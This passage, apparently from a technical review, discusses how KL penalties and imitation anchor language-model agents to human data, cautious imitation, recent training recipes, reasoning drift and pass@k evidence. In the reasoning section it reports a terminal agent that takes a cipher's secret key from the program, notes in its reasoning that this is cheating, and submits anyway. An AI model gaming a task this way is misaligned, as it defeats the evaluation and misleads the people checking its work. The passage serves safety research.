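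The team then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the more constrained trained model's choice at some of the points where the two disagreed most. Changing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the gain. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the token a trained model prefers is, on average, about the base model's second choice.

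The results support only part of the argument, because these models were finding correct answers rather than making inhuman plans. They do show that closeness at most tokens is a poor predictor of how a text will turn out, with or without a penalty.

Small differences can also build up outside the text. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated a system that gives insulin to people with diabetes, using a flawed reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy stayed close to it at every step, but the shortfalls added up and pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

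Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried penalising divergence in the states a policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. In the insulin task, the usual penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy. The best penalty on states and actions closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true goal. A strict limit on the divergence of the whole trajectory would also have restricted the drift, because the outcomes of two policies can't diverge by more than their trajectories do. An average penalty per step does not restrict drift in this way over a long run.

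For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising divergence in actions is equivalent to penalising divergence in states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to start having different effects as developers train agents over long conversations and with tools. But divergence in states is harder to measure. They had to train a second network to estimate it, and an agent in the open world can reach far more kinds of state than a simulated patient can.

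### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with the cautious one described earlier, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The cautious imitator ranks its hypotheses about the human by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. These are the credible hypotheses, and the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

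This solves the problem in the coin example. If "always tails" is still a credible hypothesis, the cautious imitator gives heads a probability of zero. More generally, the imitator never overstates how likely the human is to do something, as long as the true description of the human is among the hypotheses it keeps. Any policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the human. If α is small enough, there is a high probability that the true description always stays in the set.

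Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on roughly 4% of those. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

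The guarantees for harder problems are much weaker. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so requests become rarer over time, although they may never stop. But the bound on this sum grows with the fourth power of the inverse of the true hypothesis's starting weight, and exceeds 10^25 at a weight of one in a million. The true description of the human must also be among the hypotheses from the start, which is unrealistic for a real person. There is also no general recipe for choosing α.

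No one can compute the method at the scale of a language model. An obvious shortcut is to train several models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because a handful of models might all miss the same possibility.

Researchers raised other objections in 2021, when Cohen announced the method on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a case in which each wrong hypothesis is almost always correct, but at least one is wrong at every decision. The imitator would have to ask every time, and the number of questions would grow in proportion to one over the probability of the true hypothesis, which Christiano thought could be below 2^(−10^14).

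Cohen accepted the arithmetic and added that the proven bound was even worse, but thought the case far-fetched because most wrong hypotheses should fail early. Each observation might then eliminate half or more of them, so the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. That seems right for ordinary mistakes, but it is less reassuring about hypotheses that behave well until a mistake would do the most damage, which are the ones that matter for safety.

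In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, sketched an algorithm that asks a number of questions depending mainly on how much weight such treacherous hypotheses have relative to the true one. Christiano agreed that it solved the problem in simple cases, but thought that the ratio might be 2^100 or more. Considering so many hypotheses could also multiply the computation needed to run the system by the same factor. If many systems encountered the same unfamiliar event, they might all stop to ask for help at once, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

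Even a perfect version would have the same limitation as any anchor. People can recognise a good result, such as a cheaper battery, even when it came from steps they would never have taken. An agent that avoids everything its demonstrators might never do has to ask them before taking those steps, and they may not know the answer.

All of this applies only to agents that have an anchor. Cohen and colleagues' remark that all leading models are KL-regularised describes the situation in 2024. As of 2026, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still lists a KL penalty as the most popular safeguard against over-optimisation in training on human preferences. The theorem describes a weakness of that penalty, so it doesn't apply to reasoning models trained without one.

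## Which parts of today's agents are held close to human data?

In the agents whose developers publish the most detail, only the base model learns directly from a large body of human text. Later training relies heavily on text written by other models, and several prominent 2026 recipes do not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. The resulting policies may still be fairly close to where they began, because reinforcement learning tends to find nearby solutions, but the best evidence for this comes from small models. Tool results, memory and the other parts outside the policy are not held close to human behaviour in this way.

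### How the KL penalty came and went

KL penalties are older than chatbots. Lambert traces them to 2017, when Jaques and colleagues used one to fine-tune networks that generate sequences. The first team to train language models on human preferences, in 2019, chose a target for the divergence and had the software adjust λ, the price of drift, after each update:

λ_new = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the measured divergence minus the target, divided by the target, and limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the result is 0.5, which is capped at 0.2, so λ rises by 2%. After 35 such updates, λ has doubled. Runs that started from different random seeds ended at about the same divergence, so this early version worked more like a set amount of total divergence than a fixed penalty on each nat.

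In 2022, OpenAI also kept training InstructGPT on its pretraining text during reinforcement learning, because the model's scores on public language benchmarks had fallen. This tied the model to the original text rather than to a frozen copy of itself. It was probably the most direct link to human data in any of these training methods, but Lambert describes most such additions as temporary aids that developers remove in the next generation of models.

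Developers later settled on a small fixed weight for the penalty. The open-source training library open-instruct uses λ = 0.05, the value in the earlier examples. When reasoning models arrived, which learn from automatically checked answers, many of their developers dropped the penalty. DAPO, a recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, left it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length diverges a good deal from its starting point anyway. As noted earlier, the penalty also has less to protect against when answers are checked automatically. Practitioners still watch the divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

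### The recipes of 2026

*GLM-5* (2026) is the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Its developers used an existing training formula but removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The term may have slowed improvement because, for math and science, they kept problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve.

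A policy has to move furthest on problems like these. At λ = 0.05, the penalty would cancel about a third of the reward for improving from one success in a thousand attempts to certain success, and about 70% of the reward for improving from one in a million. Both improvements would still be worthwhile, but the training signal for them would be weaker.

Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, also have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments, and Kimi (2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

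*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tried training with and without the penalty. It taught open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. At each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, with up to 64 commands per attempt, and automatic tests scored the results. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but the reward stayed lower than in runs without it, so the final recipe sets λ to zero. With that recipe, the nine-billion-parameter model improved from 16.1% to 28.8% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1.

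This is useful but limited evidence that the penalty reduces capability. Ivison and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, and Lambert co-wrote the paper, so the lecture doesn't independently confirm it. The penalty might also help in longer runs if it prevents collapse.

The KL penalty helped in at least one setting. The agents in *ZeroGUI* (2025) learn to operate ordinary software through its screen, on tasks that a model generates. Their success rate on test tasks fell when the researchers removed the penalty, set it very low (0.01) or set it at 1. An intermediate value worked best, probably because a weaker penalty let the agents overfit to their current training tasks. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which aims to stop agents from using tools needlessly, also still penalizes divergence from a reference model. The KL penalty is disappearing from some of the most prominent recipes,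 but anyone writing a safety case has to check whether the particular model was trained with it.

### A limit that moves with the policy

Recipes without a KL penalty usually still limit how far the policy can move, but they measure the distance from the model that generated the current attempts. Engineers need this limit because reinforcement learning splits the work between two programs, a sampler that runs the policy and records its attempts and a trainer that adjusts the model's weights according to how well those attempts did.

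The two programs rarely have the same policy. To save time, Ivison and colleagues let the sampler run up to four steps behind the trainer. The programs also do their arithmetic slightly differently, so identical weights can give different probabilities. If the policies differ too much, the trainer makes the wrong updates from the attempts, and training can collapse. Long tasks make this worse. Ivison and colleagues saw more instability when attempts exceeded ten turns, and none in pilot runs with fewer than five turns.

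The remedy is to ignore the tokens on which sampler and trainer disagree most. In its reasoning stage, GLM-5's trainer discards a token if the two programs' probabilities for it differ by more than a factor of two. Ivison and colleagues use a method from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is based on the difference between the probabilities instead of their ratio, with a threshold of 0.1.

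The choice between limiting the ratio and limiting the difference matters most for rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, it grows tenfold, but the difference is less than 0.0001. A limit on the ratio would discard that token, while a limit on the difference would keep it. Keeping it makes sense for stable training, because ratios between tiny probabilities are noisy, but less sense as protection against disaster, because a model trained on human data assigns very low probabilities to disastrous actions. Cohen and colleagues object to total variation distance, on which this method is based, for a similar reason.

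Neither limit keeps the policy close to human data, because both are measured from the sampler's weights, which are replaced with newer ones during training. Suppose a model starts out overwriting files without asking 1% of the time, and the reward favours doing so. If each update can change that probability by at most 0.1, it could rise to 11% after one update, 21% after two and 91% after nine. Every update would stay within the limit, but the policy would then be about 3.9 nats from the starting model at that decision. Ivison and colleagues usually trained for 500 steps.

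A KL term whose reference model keeps changing doesn't keep the policy close to its starting model either. *GTR-Turbo* (2025), which trains agents that work from images as well as text, penalizes divergence from a merge of the starting model and every later saved version of the policy. If all the merged models count equally, the starting model makes up half of the merge after one round and less than 1% after a hundred.

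GLM-5's final training stage has a similar effect. By then the model has gone through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and the later rounds may have damaged skills from the earlier ones. To restore them, the developers use the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. The model writes an answer, and the training signal for each token is

ln( p_teacher / p_policy ).

This averages to −KL(policy‖teacher) over text that the policy writes, which has the same form as an ordinary KL penalty. But the teachers include checkpoints that had already finished reinforcement learning without a penalty. This stage therefore holds GLM-5 close to earlier versions of itself, and how close those versions were to human text depends on their earlier training.

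### Does training stay close without a penalty?

A policy may stay close to the model it started from even when training doesn't penalize drift. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three new tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools), and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Some models learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. For each method, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then used unrelated benchmarks to test what the models had forgotten.

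The two methods could reach similar scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed performance on the old benchmarks, but fine-tuning lowered it substantially, most sharply for mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and fine-tuning 0.56.

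To find out why, they ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by naming a digit, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. Many policies could therefore be perfect while lying at different distances from the starting network. Across both training methods, the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an older task, recognising clothes. In the language models, it explained 71%.

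How far the model drifted depended mainly on whose answers it learned from. When it trained only on its own correct answers, it drifted about as little as it did under full reinforcement learning. When it trained on other models' right and wrong answers, it drifted much as it did under fine-tuning. This fits the earlier arithmetic for the closest policy that always succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a simple form of reinforcement learning ends at the closest such policy the model can represent, though they note that real neural networks may not meet the proof's conditions.

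Other experiments also suggest that learning from a model's own attempts changes the model less. Lambert describes work by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate from images using compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. This measures how well a skill transfers and doesn't directly measure KL divergence, but it is what one would expect if supervised fine-tuning disturbs more of the model.

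As a safety anchor, though, the tendency has a serious gap, because the closest solution can still be far from the starting model. If that model succeeds once in a million attempts, even the closest policy that always succeeds is 13.8 nats away, and a run without a penalty will move that far if it can find such a policy. The tendency avoids unnecessary movement but doesn't limit movement that the reward requires, which may include exploiting a flaw in the reward.

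It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to the largest agents, because Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test frontier models or methods that learn from attempts by a slightly outdated version of the policy. GLM-5 and the terminal agents of Ivison and colleagues both learn this way, because waiting for every long attempt to finish would leave hardware idle. A lag of a few steps probably doesn't remove the tendency, but it does make the proof less directly applicable.

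### Imitating models instead of people

A policy that stays close to its starting model stays close to human data only if the starting model was close to it. Shenfeld and colleagues used a Qwen model that had already been post-trained, and such models are increasingly trained on one another's outputs. For their fine-tuning experiments, they took worked answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. Ivison and colleagues generated their demonstrations of terminal work with Qwen 3.6 27B. GLM-5's developers created much of their reasoning and agent data by having models attempt problems and keeping the good attempts.

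Supervised fine-tuning on data generated by another model is still imitation, and the mathematics of the KL divergence is the same, but the trusted policy is now that model instead of humans. If the model behaves in ways no person does, a good imitator will learn to do so too.

These demonstrations don't always help. Fine-tuning on terminal demonstrations lowered the nine-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, from 41.9% to 35.5%, and a larger mixture of demonstrations lowered it to 31.3%. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the model had already had extensive post-training and that some of the teachers were weak. They skipped this stage for the Qwen 3.5 models and went straight to reinforcement learning. *T1* (2026) describes a larger terminal agent for which imitation added 5.6 percentage points and reinforcement learning then added another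 14.6. The gain from reinforcement learning could reflect new abilities or better use of old ones.

### Does the reasoning still read like human text?

A modern agent usually writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or acts. This reasoning probably drifts further from human data than the final answer does. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, for example, the reward depends on whether the outcome is right, so training favours any reasoning that leads to a right outcome, whether or not a person would write it or could follow it.

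Early in 2025, DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, mixed languages in its reasoning. The reasoning was also often hard to read, even though the training objective included a KL penalty. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI examined the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and found ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in places where their usual meanings made little sense.

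The drift is uneven, and much of the text still looks normal, as in the Qwen Pilot Team's comparison described earlier. Ivison and colleagues' terminal agents wrote more per turn as training went on, but the published excerpts are in plain English.

In one excerpt, the nine-billion-parameter agent had to break a cipher, and it imported the secret key from the program that contained it. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and needed to be fixed, but then submitted the solution anyway, arguing that the instructions hadn't forbidden it. The attempt scored zero. A person reading the reasoning would have understood what the agent was doing, which is encouraging for monitoring such agents, though the behavior itself is much less encouraging.

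GLM-5's developers found another kind of drift, in which optimising on model-written text alone tended to make finished replies verbose, formulaic and recognisably artificial. To make conversation more natural, they added replies by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors" in the stage that covers general conversation. These replies tie the model's style to human data, but a model could learn that style while its reasoning on a programming task continued to drift.

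Outsiders can't measure any of this well for the most capable closed models. Developers often show users a summary instead of the original reasoning, and the summary can be in fluent English even if the original isn't.

### An open agent and a closed one, part by part

An agent has other parts besides its policy, and each could in principle have its own anchor. The table compares GLM-5, running as an agent, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The GLM-5 entries come from the paper *GLM-5*. Several Claude Code entries are missing because Anthropic publishes instructions for how Claude should behave but not a full training recipe.

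| Part | GLM-5: is it tied to human behaviour? | Claude Code: is it tied to human behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, at each token. It learned from web pages, code, books and papers, with synthetic agent trajectories given more weight late in training. | Yes, at each token. The exact mixture of data is undisclosed. |
| Trained policy | Partly. Human-written replies guide its style, but many fine-tuning examples came from models and the reasoning stage has no KL penalty. | By written rules about conduct. Any penalty for drift is undisclosed. |
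| Hidden reasoning | Only through the base model and fine-tuning. Anyone who runs the model can read it. | Any direct tie is undisclosed. |
| Tool calls | Only through the base model and fine-tuning. Later training rewards results in environments with automatic checks. | The rules about conduct apply. Any statistical tie is undisclosed. |
| Tool results | No. Other programs produce them. | No. Other programs produce them. |
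| Memory | No. It holds the agent's own earlier reasoning, along with whatever the user's software stores. | No. It holds earlier reasoning and notes, which people or the agent can write. |
| Coordination of several copies | Depends on the software that the user runs. | The agent can hand work to other copies. How it learned to do so is undisclosed. |
| Final selection | Depends on the user, who may rely on tests or judgement. | Often a person reviews the changes. Any automatic selection is undisclosed. |

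Pretraining, at the top of the table, creates the strongest tie to human data. It makes the base model close to human text, and later training either preserves some of that closeness or reduces it. Even at this stage, the data is not purely human. GLM-5's developers filtered synthetic text out of their mathematics and science data, but added synthetic agent trajectories when they extended the model to longer documents.

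Tool results have no anchor because they don't need to resemble human writing. A compiler's output, for example, is useful because it is correct. But tool results and memory affect how well an anchor on the policy works, because a KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model *given the same history*. That history is mostly human writing in a short conversation, but several hours into a programming task it may be almost entirely program output and the agent's own notes.

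GLM-5 keeps its reasoning from turn to turn during programming work, and its developers note that Claude models have done the same since Opus 4.5. This saves an agent from working everything out again, but it also keeps any odd idea from early in the task in context. A reference model given the same context may then assign high probability to further odd steps. If so, a penalty for diverging from the reference model would do little to discourage those steps, as with the silent teacher.

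Coordination raises a different difficulty because there may be no human behaviour to compare it with. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, a system that decides for itself how to divide a complex task into smaller problems, then works on them in parallel. Human teams also divide work, but no human team is made up of identical copies that start at once and share the same training. Even if each copy writes messages much as a person would, the group could act in ways for which there is no human record.

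### Rules about conduct are a different kind of limit

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company's models should behave. A KL penalty penalizes a model for doing things more or less often than a reference model does, regardless of whether those things are good or bad.

Obeying a rule and staying close to human data are different properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Suppose a rule tells an agent never to delete a file without asking, and people doing the same job ask 95% of the time. An agent that imitated those people perfectly would break the rule in one case out of twenty. An agent that always asked would obey the rule and be only about 0.05 nats from the people at each such decision. But it could also plan its work in a private shorthand that no human has ever used, and then its reasoning would be very far from human text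 even though it still obeyed the rule.

Checking a rule also takes different evidence from checking statistical closeness. An auditor can test a rule by giving the agent many chances to delete files and counting how often it asks first, without access to its probabilities. To check statistical closeness, the auditor needs a reference model and the probabilities that both models assign to each token. Anyone with enough hardware can get the trained GLM-5's probabilities, but comparing it with its starting point also requires the earlier checkpoint. With a closed product, usually only the developer can make that comparison.

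## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the human-trained model lacked?

Reinforcement learning mostly makes small open models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce occasionally. But it can also make a model reliable at problems it had almost no chance of solving before, mainly by improving the small steps in long solutions.

A model that occasionally solves a problem can learn to solve it reliably with little drift from human data, but one that almost never solves it must drift much further. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, developers could therefore keep a model close to human data and lose little capability, but if it creates new abilities, keeping the model close would block some of the most valuable gains.

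### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures which problems a model can solve at all. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

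Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, if a test has two problems and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the 30% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

The measure has several weaknesses, including that it counts lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a widely used test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right one. Results also depend on k, the number of attempts. Even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts, but a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%. The tests are also small. An AIME paper has 15 problems and a year's two papers have 30, so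 one problem can move a score by three percentage points or more. Finally, if the pretraining text included the test problems, a base model may be recalling answers that it seems to work out.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence against the view that reinforcement learning adds new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

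A seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Among the school arithmetic problems they checked, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. Among those from a version of AIME 2024 without the easily guessed problems, five of six did, excluding one unclear case.

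*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, although the differences at 256 attempts were small.

| Model and test | Pass@1, before and after training | Pass@256, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, competition mathematics (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
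| Qwen3-8B, 120 AIME problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.8% → 28.3% | 68.3% → 66.8% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes flatly from a similar test that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's abilities. In that test, training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, one problem would account for that drop. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, the model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but did solve 5.4% that the base model had not. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a problem can succeed in one batch of attempts and fail in the next.

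Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve, though this model imitated another model rather than people.

A KL penalty can't explain why reinforcement learning failed to do the same, because Yue and colleagues left it out of the run in the table's first row. When they added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell considerably, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's variety. The developers of Skywork-OR1 found that a penalty did more harm. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a KL term pulled their model back towards the reference model, and its AIME scores levelled off. The two teams started from different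 models, so the harm may depend on the starting model and the penalty's weight.

### Can better sampling replace the training?

If training only sharpens what a base model already prefers, sharpening the model's output directly should work about as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this without any training, reward or verifier. It raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α greater than one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which makes likely answers even more likely.

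Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose a model begins a solution with opening A 40% of the time, and A always leads to the same solution. It begins with B 60% of the time, and B leads to one of three equally likely solutions. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, which increases B's lead. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so A becomes more likely than B. Power sampling, which works on whole solutions in this way, therefore favours an opening with one strong continuation over an opening with several weak ones.

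Calculating the sharpened probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible answer. Karan and Du instead have the model write a block of text, then rewrite everything after a random point. They compare how likely the old and new versions are under the base model, correcting for how likely the model was to propose each one. The new version usually replaces the old one if it is more probable, and sometimes even if it is less probable. After many repetitions, the results approach samples from the sharpened distribution.

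With three small models, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It sometimes did better on tasks unlike those used in training, such as programming, and its answers stayed more varied. If this held generally, much of the benefit of reinforcement learning would be available without changing the policy.

Later tests of power sampling were less favourable. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found that it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training, depending on the model. On AIME it did not consistently beat ordinary sampling, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, partly because the sampler handled long answers poorly. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) approximated the sharpened distribution more closely, but this beat low-temperature sampling only when the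 base model already suited the task. Sharpening therefore seems to explain part of the gain from training on easier problems and much less on hard ones.

### A few decisions carry most of the gain

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few uncertain points. Reinforcement learning is also selective. In the token swaps described earlier, the Qwen Pilot Team showed that a small share of tokens can account for a trained model's advantage. Zhang and colleagues then tested which of these token choices matter and whether simple rules could reproduce them.

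In one experiment, a four-billion-parameter base model ran alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, the trained model's choice was used, and otherwise the token was sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% for the base model alone to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone, so the combination recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

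The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2% and produced 35% of the trained model's gain. The word probably prompts a style of careful reasoning that the base model could already produce but seldom did.

The later choices mattered more and were harder to imitate. After the same opening, using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7% accuracy. Trained reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of the hybrid's successful answers, three-quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model seems to have learned when a particular choice helps, which a fixed rule can't capture.

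*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that training changes a model's final choices without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits the view that training mostly changes how a model uses its existing abilities.

The hybrid also did better with 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), solving 67.5% of problems compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. This suggests the trained model's decisions can be useful even when its own answers have become less varied. Zhang and colleagues stress that the result doesn't prove training created new lines of reasoning.

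A policy can change few tokens and still have a large KL divergence from the base model. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which roughly 250 came from the trained model. If the base model would have chosen each of those 250 tokens 30% of the time, always choosing them would add about 300 nats. Many of the changes were probably unnecessary, so a policy might get the same accuracy while staying much closer to the base model, but a developer with a tight KL limit would have to find the changes that matter.

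### Where training extends a model's reach

The replies to Yue and colleagues argue that training for longer, or on the right problems, gives a different result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand what a model can solve.

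Long training may also require changing the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a KL penalty, but replaced the reference model and restarted the optimiser when scores dropped sharply or the KL divergence suddenly rose. Gains from such a run therefore show what longer training can do, but not what it could do if the policy had to stay close to a fixed model of human behaviour.

The benefit of longer training may depend on how much the model already knows. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Training on common digits narrowed the range of what the network could do. Training on rare digits widened that range at first, but the network later forgot the common digits and its overall range shrank. In language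 models, too, training on a mix of easy and hard problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while training on hard problems did the most to widen the range of problems the model could solve.

This helps explain why the results conflict. In an unfamiliar domain, a model has little to forget, so new abilities show up in pass@k. In mathematics, where the base model is already strong, losses on easier problems can hide gains on harder ones.

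Very hard problems are also difficult to learn from, because standard training scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues first had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and continued with reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times.

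Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models of seven or eight billion parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, rather than 312, so the models must have stopped solving 38 others that they could solve before.

The teacher supplied solutions, so the gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone. The main comparison has no model that received the teacher's solutions without the later reinforcement learning, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each and 23% with 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 20% with one attempt for the base version of that model. Some of the improvement may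 therefore come from learning to finish answers or to present them in the form the test required.

### How small skills become new abilities

Training can create a new ability without teaching any new step. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in a quadrillion attempts, too rarely to show up in any practical test. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 61% of the time. This would count as a new ability on any pass@k test, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

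Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with invented puzzles that were unlikely to appear in any training data. The puzzles used four systems of rules, including a simplified code machine and moves on a Rubik's cube. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, with no KL penalty in the objective, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

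Training raised the success rate to at least one in eight on 22.6% of the chains that a model had previously failed in all 128 attempts. The average success rate on these chains was about 60%. Success on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps (0.69 to 0.96). The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had mastered before training.

A model can fail 128 times on a problem it is able to solve. In the paper's example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the chain about once in 400 attempts, and would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time. So some of the apparently new abilities were probably present before reinforcement learning, but rarely showed. The puzzles also specified which operations to perform and in what order, whereas solving an open-ended problem includes finding the right sequence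 of steps.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The models had to find the sequence of moves themselves, and earned a reward only if they found every correct move.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models while pass@1 kept improving. A move with a 4% chance would appear in 16 attempts about half the time, so the earlier model could already find some of these moves. But the size and direction of the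 change varied a good deal between positions, so training did more than sharpen the model's existing preferences evenly.

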